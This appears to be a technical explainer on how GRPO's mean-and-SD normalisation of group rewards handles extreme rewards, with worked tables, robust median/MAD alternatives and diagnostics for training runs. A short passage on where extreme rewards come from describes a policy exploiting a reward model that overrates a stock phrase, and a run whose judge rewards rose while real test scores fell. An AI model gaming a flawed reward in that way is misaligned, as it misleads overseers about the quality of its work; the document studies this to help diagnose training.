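# Extreme rewards and group-normalised advantages in preference fine-tuning: mean and standard deviation, median and MAD, and other robust scalings

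## How a group of scored responses becomes a training signal

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. After the model has learned to predict text, it is trained to write the kind of response that people prefer. The model answers prompts, another system scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained is called the policy.

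Some methods sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores. The best-known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (SD). Both statistics are sensitive to extreme values, so one score far from the rest can change the update for every response in the group.

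Group methods are now common, though the evidence for this is mostly passing remarks. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes GRPO's design as widely used in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about long documents, describes GRPO as gaining traction for language models in general. Neither paper counts training runs, and the survey's remark concerns mathematics, so it is harder to say how much preference fine-tuning uses GRPO.

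### Reward models, judges and rules

A response's score is called its reward. In the classic preference set-up, people see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices to output a single number for any response. The usual training loss uses the logistic function to convert the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The loss also sets no highest or lowest possible score.

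A judge model is a cheaper substitute. It is a general language model instructed to grade a response, say from 1 to 10. Its grades have a fixed range and are coarse enough that ties are common.

A verifiable reward comes from a rule that checks something definite, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, and typically returns 1 or 0. The rule can be wrong (it may fail to parse a correct answer), but it can't return a 9 when every other response in the group got about 1, as a reward model can. There is usually no independent check on whether a reward model's 9 is a scoring error or an unusually good response.

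GRPO accepts rewards of either kind, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The original experiments fell between the two. *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a trained reward model, which returns graded numbers, but that model's training data came from a rule about whether answers were correct. GRPO therefore used learned scores from the start, but those scores were meant to measure correctness rather than human preference.

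### One GRPO step

For each prompt, training samples $G$ responses from the current policy. Each response is called a rollout, and the $G$ rollouts together form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, whereas Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, treats 8 to 32 as high and notes that memory and throughput often force smaller groups.

The reward model or rule then scores every rollout, which yields rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, the signed weight that decides how strongly training pushes for or against that response:

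$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{SD}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take a group of eight with rewards from 0.9 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1. The mean is 1.25 and the SD is 0.229.

| Reward | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Advantage | −1.53 | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1.53 |

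The SD here has $G$ in its denominator, but implementations differ. In *Lecture 4* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert writes the formula with $G$, but his code calls PyTorch's default SD, which divides by $G - 1$. With eight rollouts, that makes every advantage about 6% smaller, which is harmless unless someone compares two codebases and mistakes the difference for an effect of the method. The code also adds 0.0001 to the SD, which keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero when all rollouts in a group get the same reward. Lambert lists that failure among the silent bugs of such training.

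A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, and the gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely. To update the model, GRPO multiplies this gradient by the response's advantage. The parameters move along the gradient for the rollout with reward 1.6, with weight 1.53, and against the gradient for the rollout with reward 0.9, with the same weight. Every token in a response gets the same advantage because the reward model scores only the finished text.

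The last ingredient limits how far the policy can move on one batch of rollouts. Sampling is expensive, so training often takes several optimisation steps on the same rollouts, and after the first of these the policy no longer matches the one that wrote them. GRPO tracks the mismatch with a ratio $\rho$, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The contribution of a token to the objective is

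$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits. GRPO took this device over from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Once the token has become more than 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling, the second term is the smaller one and no longer depends on the parameters, so the gradient for that token vanishes. With a negative advantage the same happens once the ratio falls below 0.8.

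This clipping limits the ratio but not the size of the advantage, so it does not protect against extreme rewards. As Lambert explains, every ratio equals 1 at the first step after sampling, so the clip has no effect at that step. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per round of sampling, so in its experiments each advantage entered the gradient at full weight.

The full objective averages these token terms over each response and then over the group. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO usually includes this penalty in the reward, but GRPO puts it in the loss, so the group's mean and SD don't include it.

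### Why subtract a centre and divide by a scale

The value that a method subtracts from each reward, here the mean, is the centre of the group, and many papers call it the baseline. Without a baseline, all eight responses in the example would have positive weights, and training would push all of them up, including the worst. Given enough samples, training would still favour the better responses, because probabilities sum to one and pushing those responses up harder eventually pushes the others down. But the useful information is in the differences between rewards, which are at most 0.7, while the weights would be around 1.25. Since a reward model's zero is arbitrary, the weights could just as easily be around 100, and then chance in which responses the policy sampled would affect training far more than those differences.

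Subtracting a constant removes that noise without changing the average update. The reason is a short calculation. If $\pi(o)$ is the probability of response $o$, then the expected gradient of its logarithm is

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\, \nabla \log \pi(o) = \sum_o \nabla \pi(o) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

so any constant times this gradient averages to zero. Strictly, the constant must not depend on the response that it multiplies, and the group mean does, because it includes that response's own reward. The damage is slight. A little algebra shows that the reward minus the group mean is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the reward minus the mean of the *other* rollouts. With eight rollouts, mean-centring is therefore the leave-one-out version with every weight shrunk to seven eighths.

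PPO gets its baseline from a separate value model, a network that predicts the expected reward at every token. *DeepSeekMath* drops the value model because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train well when only the last token carries a reward. The paper also argues that comparing responses to the same question suits reward models, since they are trained on such comparisons.

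The divisor, here the SD, is the scale, and it is meant to make updates comparable across prompts. Without a scale, a prompt whose rewards span 5 would get roughly fifty times the weight of one whose rewards span 0.1. Lambert gives a similar reason for normalising advantages over a whole batch in PPO, which is to keep gradient sizes steady between batches. After division by the SD, the squared advantages in a group add up to exactly $G$, so the total is the same for every prompt, whatever its rewards.

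This seems to me the less secure of the two operations.

The argument for the centre relies on an identity, but no similar identity holds for the scale, because each response's own reward also enters the SD. Dividing by the SD also discards information about how far apart the rewards are. The rewards in the example group span 0.7, so the logistic formula implies that people would prefer the best response to the worst only about two times in three. After the division, the advantages are as large as if the rewards had spanned 7. Some later methods drop the SD for reasons like these.

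*DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence that graded weights help. It compared GRPO with a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones, and GRPO did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But GRPO also penalises bad answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grading.

### The median, the MAD and their price

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are long-established substitutes for the mean and SD that are less affected by extreme values. The median is the middle value of the sorted data, or the average of the two middle values when the number of values is even. The MAD measures spread as the median of the values' absolute distances from their median.

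Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, use five measurements of a length, listed here in ascending order: 6.25, 6.27, 6.28, 6.31 and 6.34. The median is 6.28. The distances from it, sorted, are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, so the MAD is 0.03. If someone misplaces a decimal point and records 6.31 as 63.1, the median is still 6.28. The largest distance becomes 56.82, but the MAD is still 0.03 because the middle distance hasn't changed. The mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65.

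For normally distributed data the MAD is smaller than the SD, because half of all values lie within 0.6745 SDs of the centre. Multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of the SD. Rousseeuw and Hubert include this factor in the definition of the MAD and so report 0.044 for the five measurements, while Kim's training formula leaves it out. Here "MAD" means the median distance without the factor.

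These statistics differ in their breakdown point and efficiency. The breakdown point is the largest share of the values that could be replaced by arbitrary numbers without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and the SD, because one bad value can move either of them arbitrarily far. For the median and the MAD, it approaches one half as the sample grows. Efficiency measures precision on clean data and is the variance of the standard estimator divided by the variance of the substitute. For large normal samples, the MAD's efficiency is about 37% relative to the SD. The median's is about 64% relative to the mean, so a median of 100 values is about as precise as a mean of 64.

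The textbook figures, though, are limits as the sample size grows, and groups of rollouts are small samples. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, derived the breakdown points for small samples and estimated the other figures by simulating ten million samples from a normal distribution at each size up to 100.

| Group size | Bad values tolerated | Efficiency of median | Efficiency of MAD | Error of MAD × 1.4826 as estimate of SD |
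|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 16% too low |
| 4 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 26% too low |
| 8 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 11% too low |
| 16 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 5% too low |
| 64 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1% too low |

With two rollouts, the median equals the mean, so it offers no protection against extreme rewards. With eight, the median and the MAD withstand three bad rewards, and the median loses less precision than the textbook figure suggests. With four, the MAD's efficiency of 0.86 relative to the SD is partly due to bias, since an estimate that comes out too low also varies less. Correcting both the MAD and the SD for bias lowers that efficiency to about 0.55.

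These efficiencies all assume normal data and can be higher or lower for other distributions. For uniformly distributed values, for instance, the large-sample efficiency of the median is only about 33%, while for heavy-tailed data the median can be more precise than the mean. Rewards of 0 and 1 are far from normal, and a reward model's scores may not be normal either. *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) notes that the median and MAD need more samples for the same precision when outliers are not a problem, but adds that the efficiency of the mean and SD can fall arbitrarily low even when the data depart only slightly from normal.

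## What one extreme reward does to the mean and standard deviation

Suppose that one reward in a group of $G$ rollouts increases by $\Delta$ and the others stay the same. The arithmetic is the same whether the increase comes from a scoring error or from a response that really is that unusual. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of the general result to motivate a robust variant of GRPO.

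Write $m$ and $s$ for the original mean and SD, and $r_j$ for the reward that changes. The rewards now add up to $\Delta$ more, so the mean rises by $\Delta/G$. The squared SD is the mean of the squared rewards minus the square of the mean. The mean of the squares rises by $(2\Delta r_j + \Delta^2)/G$, and the square of the mean rises by $2m\Delta/G + \Delta^2/G^2$. Subtracting gives

$$s_\Delta^2 = s^2 + \frac{2\Delta\,(r_j - m)}{G} + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\Delta^2$$

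When $\Delta$ is large, the last term swamps the other two, and the SD is roughly $|\Delta|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The extreme reward then lies about $\Delta(G-1)/G$ above the new mean, and every other reward lies about $\Delta/G$ below it. Dividing these distances by the SD cancels $\Delta$, which leaves

$$A_j \to \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_i \to -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}} \quad \text{for every } i \neq j$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, both signs reverse. The advantages of any two of the other responses differ by $(r_i - r_k)/s_\Delta$, which goes to zero as $s_\Delta$ grows. In the limit, the advantages depend only on which response was extreme and in which direction.

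### The example group

The group of eight from the previous section has rewards from 0.9 to 1.6. If the reward model returns 9.0 for the last response instead of 1.6, so that $\Delta$ is 7.4, the mean rises from 1.25 to 2.175 and the SD from 0.229 to 2.586. All seven ordinary responses then have negative advantages, from −0.49 for the reward of 0.9 to −0.26 for the reward of 1.5, and the extreme response gets 2.64. The difference between the advantages for rewards 0.9 and 1.5 falls from 2.62 in the clean group to 0.23.

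The last reward doesn't have to reach 9.0 for most of this to happen:

| Last reward | Mean | SD | Its advantage | Advantages of the other seven | Gap between 0.9 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.229 | 1.53 | −1.53 to 1.09 | 2.62 |
| 2.0 | 1.30 | 0.324 | 2.16 | −1.23 to 0.62 | 1.85 |
| 3.6 | 1.50 | 0.815 | 2.58 | −0.74 to 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 9.0 | 2.175 | 2.586 | 2.64 | −0.49 to −0.26 | 0.23 |
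| 90.0 | 12.30 | 29.37 | 2.65 | −0.39 to −0.37 | 0.02 |

The extreme response's advantage levels off early. At a reward of 3.6 it is already 2.58, close to its limit of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. The differences in advantage among the other responses (the clean contrast) keep shrinking as the extreme reward grows.

The squared advantages always add up to eight here. In the clean group, differences among the seven responses with rewards from 0.9 to 1.5 account for 67% of that total. When the last reward is 9.0, they account for only 0.5%, and nearly all the rest comes from the contrast between the extreme response and the average of the other seven. The optimiser then makes the extreme response more likely and the other seven less likely, almost regardless of which of the seven were good.

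### A shifted centre and an inflated scale

Two separate things go wrong here, and a fix for one need not fix the other. The extreme reward drags the mean upwards, which changes the signs of some advantages. It also inflates the SD, which shrinks the differences between them. Since the clean mean and SD are known in this example, each error can be applied alone to the contaminated rewards:

| Mean and SD in use | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.3 | Reward 1.5 | Reward 9.0 |
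|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean, clean SD | −1.53 | −0.65 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 33.8 |
| Shifted mean, clean SD | −5.56 | −4.69 | −3.82 | −2.95 | 29.8 |
| Clean mean, inflated SD | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Shifted mean, inflated SD | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 2.64 |

If only the mean is shifted, the advantages of the responses with rewards of 1.3 and 1.5 change from positive to negative, but the advantages for rewards of 0.9 and 1.5 still differ by 2.62. If only the SD is inflated, every advantage has the right sign, but that difference is 0.23. No choice of centre can restore the difference, because the centre cancels when one advantage is subtracted from another. Using the clean mean and SD restores both the signs and the difference, but it gives the extreme response a weight of 33.8, a problem that any robust replacement has to deal with.

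If one reward in a group of eight rises by a large amount and another falls by the same amount, the mean does not change but the standard deviation grows. As the amount increases, the two extreme advantages tend to 2 and −2, and the other six tend to zero.

Li and colleagues measured both effects on rewards from a real reward model. They took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses to mathematics problems, shifted one reward at a time, and recomputed the advantages without training anything. They measured shifts in units of 1.165, the SD of all the saved rewards pooled together. A shift of 4 units made the scale 6.9 times as large and left 0.145 of the clean contrast. A shift of 16 units made the scale 27.4 times as large and left 0.036 of the contrast. Replacing the mean with a robust centre, while still dividing by the root-mean-square distance from that centre, reduced the displacement of the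 centre at 16 units from 1.000 to 0.060 units, but the remaining contrast was 0.035, no better than with the mean.

The formula for $s_\Delta$ predicts these inflation factors almost exactly. The experiment's more useful result is that the typical SD within a group was only 0.165, while rewards varied about seven times as much across the whole dataset. An error that looks ordinary among all rewards can therefore be very large within its group. By the formula, a shift of one unit doubles the scale in a group of 16 and halves the clean contrast. The researchers chose the sizes of the shifts, so the experiment does not show how often a reward model makes errors that large.

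Kim defines a sign flip as a case where a small group's shifted mean gives a response's advantage the opposite sign from the one it would have relative to the mean of 128 rollouts. To test how such flips affect training, Kim trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in groups of eight, and reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages. Final accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs rose, and reversing 5% of them lowered it by about 4%.

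That experiment probably overstates the harm from a shifted mean. Random reversals affect large advantages as often as small ones, whereas a small shift of the mean reverses only the advantages of responses near the centre, which were already small. In the example group, a last reward just above 2.0 reverses only the advantage of the response with reward 1.3, which was 0.22 in the clean group. A last reward of 9.0 reverses even the advantage of the response with reward 1.5, the second best of eight in the clean group.

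The group's mean can shift even without a faulty reward model. Many training runs add several reward terms, such as one for correctness and others for format or style. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can then get a negative advantage, because the other terms can raise the group's mean above that response's total reward.

### When the extreme reward is low

Lowering the smallest reward in the clean group from 0.9 to −6.5, a change of −7.4, mirrors the earlier result. The mean falls to 0.325 and the SD is again 2.586. The extreme response gets an advantage of −2.64, and the other seven get positive advantages between 0.26 and 0.49. Training therefore reinforces the responses with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, which were among the worst in the group, and gives each of them more than half the weight of the best response.

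A weight that all ordinary responses share should have little effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it can still add noise. An experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, comes close to isolating the effect of this shared weight. They trained only on mathematics problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, where GRPO's advantages are mostly zero. In one variant, they added two or three imaginary rewards of 0 when computing the mean and SD, which gave each of eight correct responses an advantage of about 0.5 or 0.6. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 29.2 or 30.7. It lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 38.7 to 32.9 or 35.9, which is below or about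 level with its score before training.

In another variant, the zeros belonged to real responses. The researchers prompted the model to write wrong solutions and put two in each group of eight. The six correct responses then got 0.58 each, much as with the imaginary zeros, and the two wrong ones got −1.73. This raised the averages to 31.5 and 41.2, the best results for both models. So giving every decent response the same positive weight doesn't cause the harm, at least when the low-scoring responses are really bad and training can move away from them. If a very low reward comes from a scoring error, the largest weight in the group pushes the model away from a response that may have been fine. The experiment covered only right-or-wrong rewards, so applying it to preference scores is an inference.

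### How group size changes the effect

Changing one of a group's $G$ rewards by $\Delta$ moves the mean by $\Delta/G$ and, for large $\Delta$, increases the SD by roughly $|\Delta|/\sqrt{G}$. As the group gets larger, the shift in the mean therefore shrinks faster than the increase in the SD. The table gives shifts in units of the clean SD and assumes the altered reward started at the group's mean.

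| Group size | Limit for the extreme response | Limit for the others | Shift that halves the clean contrast | Shift that moves the mean by one clean SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | no contrast to lose | 2 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 64 | 7.94 | −0.13 | 14.0 | 64 |

In a group of four, an extreme reward that substantially reduces the contrast between the other advantages also substantially shifts the mean. In a group of 64, a reward that is off by 14 SDs halves the contrast but moves the mean by less than a quarter of an SD. In large groups, the main concern with extreme rewards is therefore their effect on the standard deviation.

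Larger groups are also more likely to contain an extreme reward. If each response independently has a 1% chance of an extreme reward, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with 47% of groups of 64.

With only two rollouts, each reward's distance from the mean is half the difference between the two rewards. This is also the SD, so the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the SD keeps only the sign of the difference. Rewards of 1.0 and 1.1 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 1.0 and 9.0. An extreme reward can then do harm only by reversing the order of the two responses, but a reversal does the same harm whether the rewards are 0.01 or 8 apart.

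In all these formulas, $n$ is the number of rewards the software pools when it computes the mean and SD, which may not be the number of rollouts. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on multi-step tasks in groups of four, but the software pooled every step of every attempt, which made about 200 values. With an SD that divides by $n-1$, the largest possible advantage among $n$ values is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in size, which is above the limit for four values but within the limit for 200.

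### What the standard formula gets right

The limit $\sqrt{G-1}$ is also an upper bound on the size of any advantage, whatever the rewards. Suppose one advantage has size $M$. The advantages sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ must sum to a value of size $M$ with the opposite sign. Their squares then sum to at least $M^2/(G-1)$, with equality when they are all equal. The squares of all $G$ advantages sum to $G$, so $M^2 + M^2/(G-1)$ can't exceed $G$, and therefore $M$ can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$.

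Subtracting the mean without dividing by the SD does not limit the weight of an extreme response. In the example group, the extreme response would have a weight of 6.8 with a reward of 9.0 and 77.7 with a reward of 90, while no clean response had a weight above 0.35. GRPO's division by the SD prevents what could be a very large update, but leaves one that is mostly wasted. This is a reasonable trade-off for a run in which extreme rewards are rare.

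An extreme reward is hard to detect from the advantages. Rousseeuw and Hubert compute standardised scores for five length measurements, one of which has been changed to 63.1 by mistake. The wrong value scores only 1.79, when even the clean data had a score of 1.41. The other four score −0.45 each, so a cutoff of 2.5 flags nothing. Statisticians call this failure to detect outliers masking, and it gets worse with several outliers. Shiffler studied the cap on a single outlier's score in 1988, and Chamness and Traylor (2016) extend it to several outliers in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*. If $k$ of the $G$ rewards in a group share the same very high value, their advantages tend to $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of eight, two such rewards get advantages of only 1.73 each, yet they push the other six down to −0.58.

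One extreme reward has less effect when rewards are bounded. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a group of eight, the SD is at most 0.5 and, unless all the rewards are equal, at least 0.331. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) therefore finds that dividing by the SD stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates an SD of 0.124 for a lone success in a group of 64, so the factor there is about 4.

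But a bound is only reassuring if it is narrow compared with the usual spread within a group. Suppose that a judge model grades four responses 7 and four others 8. The advantages are −1 and 1. If the judge gives one of the 7s a 1 instead, that response gets −2.59, the remaining 7s turn slightly positive, and the gap between a 7 and an 8 falls from 2 to 0.45. The scale from 1 to 10 did nothing to prevent this. (Bounded rewards that nearly agree have the opposite problem, since a tiny SD magnifies noise.)

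With right-or-wrong rewards, the pattern that looks like damage in the example group can be what the designer wants. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the correct ones get $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and the wrong ones get $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A lone success among eight gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, the same values that an infinitely extreme reward would produce. No contrast is lost, because the seven failures all had the same reward. On a hard problem, the one correct answer is the most useful response in the group. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) builds this into its method by giving rare correct responses to hard prompts a positive advantage and wrong ones exactly zero. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) measures rarity by the size of the advantage, which is largest for a lone 1 among zeros or a lone 0 among ones.

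*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) proposes a rule that makes rarity count for less. A correct response has the same weight however many others were correct, and only the weight of the wrong responses varies, so that the total is zero.

How much a lone success moves the model depends on how similar the responses' gradients are, as well as on the SD of the rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group's update equals the SD times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. For eight responses the SD is 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four, and the paper concludes that the update is shorter with one success. That conclusion ignores averaging, which makes the mean of four gradients shorter than a single gradient unless all four point the same way. If the eight gradients had equal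 lengths and unrelated directions, the two updates would be equally long.

This defence applies to preference scores only to the extent that the reward model is reliable at the extremes. If its scores are accurate, 9.0 against 1.5 implies that people would almost always prefer the extreme response, while 1.5 against 0.9 implies a preference of only about 65%. GRPO is then right to devote nearly the whole update to the extreme response, and losing the contrast among the other responses matters little. If the 9.0 is an error, the same update gives close to the largest possible weight to whatever caused the error and wastes seven usable comparisons.

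## Checking whether a training run has the problem

The harm extreme rewards do depends on how often they occur, how much they shrink the differences between the other rollouts' advantages, and whether they are errors. To check this, a developer needs the raw reward of every rollout, saved with its group and text. The advantages alone are not enough, because they are capped at $\sqrt{G-1}$ and so don't show how extreme the rewards were.

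### Where extreme rewards come from

A reward model can badly misjudge responses unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning then makes the overrated responses more common. A stock phrase that the reward model overrates might first appear in one rollout of eight, and a few hundred steps later in seven of eight. By then no high reward stands out and the group's statistics look healthy, although the reward model still overrates the phrase as much as before. Checking only the last checkpoint can therefore miss the problem.

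Rules and judge models can give wrong rewards in other ways. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a verifier that compares strings and so rejects $1/e^2 - 1/6$ when the reference answer is $(6-e^2)/(6e^2)$, which is the same number. In Kim's experiments on competition mathematics, a correct answer earns 2 and an answer that the parser can't read earns 0. If all eight answers in a group are correct but the parser can't read one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. The same problem arises when a judge model's reply contains no readable grade and the software records a 0.

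Penalties can produce extreme rewards without any error. Plesner and colleagues rewarded each program with the share of three unit tests it passed, but gave −0.25 to any response without a marked block of code. If four responses pass all three tests and four pass two, the difference in advantage between passing three tests and passing two is 2. If one of the weaker four gets the penalty instead, that difference falls to 0.84.

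An extreme reward can also be deserved. *GAPO* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robust variant of GRPO for code editing and describes outliers as noise. Its reward averages two terms, one for whether the output exactly matches the user's edit and one for how similar the two texts are. An exact match scores 1, and anything else scores less than 0.5. In a group with one exact match, the high outlier is the only response that got the edit right.

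### How heavy the tails are within a group

Recent measurements suggest that a reward model's scores for a single prompt are often close to normal, and that low outliers are at least as common as high ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, sampled 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a symmetric distribution has zero). The most skewed one had an excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for normal data, of 1.19.

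A kurtosis of 4.19 limits how many of the 8,192 scores can be extreme. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised scores (3 for normal data), so the fourth powers here add up to 8,192 × 4.19. At most 46 responses can therefore lie more than 5.2 SDs from the mean, which is about the distance that halves the clean contrast in a group of eight. Even with 46 such responses, fewer than 5% of groups of eight would contain one.

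*BEACON* (2025), which studies when to stop sampling responses, found that scores for a typical prompt were roughly normally distributed, but occasionally a prompt had mostly high scores and a few very low ones. *AdaBoN* (2025) found generally smooth distributions. For responses from the language model Qwen, the skewness depended on the reward model.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that the scores for each prompt formed two clusters with all three reward models it used. The paper suggests that the clusters may come from the reward models' training loss, which separates preferred from rejected responses. But its published examples are mathematics problems, so the clusters may simply be right and wrong answers.

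For code editing, Zhang and colleagues classified the rewards of each training prompt before training began. About 68% of prompts had roughly normal rewards, 14.4% had a long tail on the high side and 15.5% had one on the low side. (The text gives the skewed share as 19.9%, but the two slices of its chart add up to 29.9%.)

All these studies sampled from fixed models, so they don't show what the tails look like after thousands of steps of training against the same reward model, when exploits have had time to develop. A threshold in raw reward units also doesn't carry over from one reward model to another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that several reward models gave to one-word answers to a single question, and found large differences in scale and range.

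### An error or a rare success

The eight rewards in the example group could come from a reward model that misjudged an ordinary response, or from a group with one excellent response. Every statistic computed from the rewards, including robust ones like the median and MAD, would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the rewards.

Rescoring with a second reward model can help show whether an extreme reward is deserved. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of their 70-billion-parameter model. They then took the response each small model scored highest among up to 8,192 and looked up the large model's score for it. A developer can run a smaller version of this check by rescoring every response in the groups with the most extreme rewards and seeing whether the extreme response keeps its rank.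 Comparing ranks is safer than comparing raw scores because the two models may use different scales.

The second model should come from a different base model if possible. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* concludes that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their pretrained base model, so two reward models with the same base may make the same mistakes. More preference data for the first reward model would also help, but the benefit grows slowly. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain in the large model's score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

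A run that looks successful from its rewards alone can look different on a trustworthy outside measure. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using a 4-billion-parameter judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The judge's rewards kept rising during training, but the model's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. When the model was trained with the real tests instead of the judge, its score reached 0.900. The gap between the judge's rewards and the test scores doesn't reflect only the judge's errors, because the judge graded training problems and the real tests covered validation problems.

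An even easier check is to read the responses with extreme rewards. Fifty take perhaps an hour, and parser failures, cut-off answers and penalties are usually obvious, especially if the log lists each term of the reward separately. If most of the extremes share one such cause, the developer should fix the parser or the reward before changing the normalisation. When the parser rejects a correct answer in a group of eight, a robust centre and scale would protect the other seven responses, but the correct answer would still have the lowest score in the group.

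### Plots, ratios and contrast

The first check is to plot the rewards from a few hundred groups, with one row per group and one dot per reward, after subtracting each group's median. A histogram of all rewards together can hide extreme rewards, because typical rewards differ from prompt to prompt and a reward that is extreme in its group may be ordinary overall. The per-group plot also shows whether the extremes are high or low and whether rewards form clusters.

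The next check is the ratio of each group's SD to 1.4826 times its MAD. This ratio should be around 1 for normally distributed rewards and much larger when a group contains an extreme reward.

| Rewards in the group | SD | 1.4826 × MAD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.297 | 0.77 |
| Same, but the last is 2.0 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 1.1 |
| Same, but the last is 3.6 | 0.815 | 0.297 | 2.8 |
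| Same, but the last is 9.0 | 2.586 | 0.297 | 8.7 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 1.940 | 0.445 | 4.4 |
| Seven 1s and one 0 | 0.331 | 0 | undefined |

The last two rows show where the ratio can be misleading. The group with two clusters has a ratio of 4.4 although no single reward stands out, and if the clusters are good and bad answers, GRPO is treating the group correctly. When more than half the rewards are equal, the MAD is zero and the ratio is undefined, so it is of little use for right-or-wrong rewards. With two rollouts, the ratio is 0.67 for any two different rewards.

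A ratio of 1.5 or even 2 in a single group means little, because it can arise by chance. The small-sample efficiencies that Park, Kim and Wang computed imply that the MAD varies by about 40% of its average from one clean group of eight to the next. It is better to compare the distribution of ratios over a few thousand groups with the distribution from simulated normal data in groups of the same size. An excess of large ratios over that baseline is evidence of the problem.

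The ratio suggests that contrast is missing, and the third check measures the contrast directly. Li and colleagues define it for a set $H$ of $h$ responses with ordinary rewards as the root-mean-square difference between their advantages:

$$C_H = \sqrt{\frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<k} (A_i - A_k)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in $H$. For the seven ordinary responses in the example group, the contrast is 0.118. In the clean group, the same seven have a contrast of 1.33, so the extreme reward left about 9% of it.

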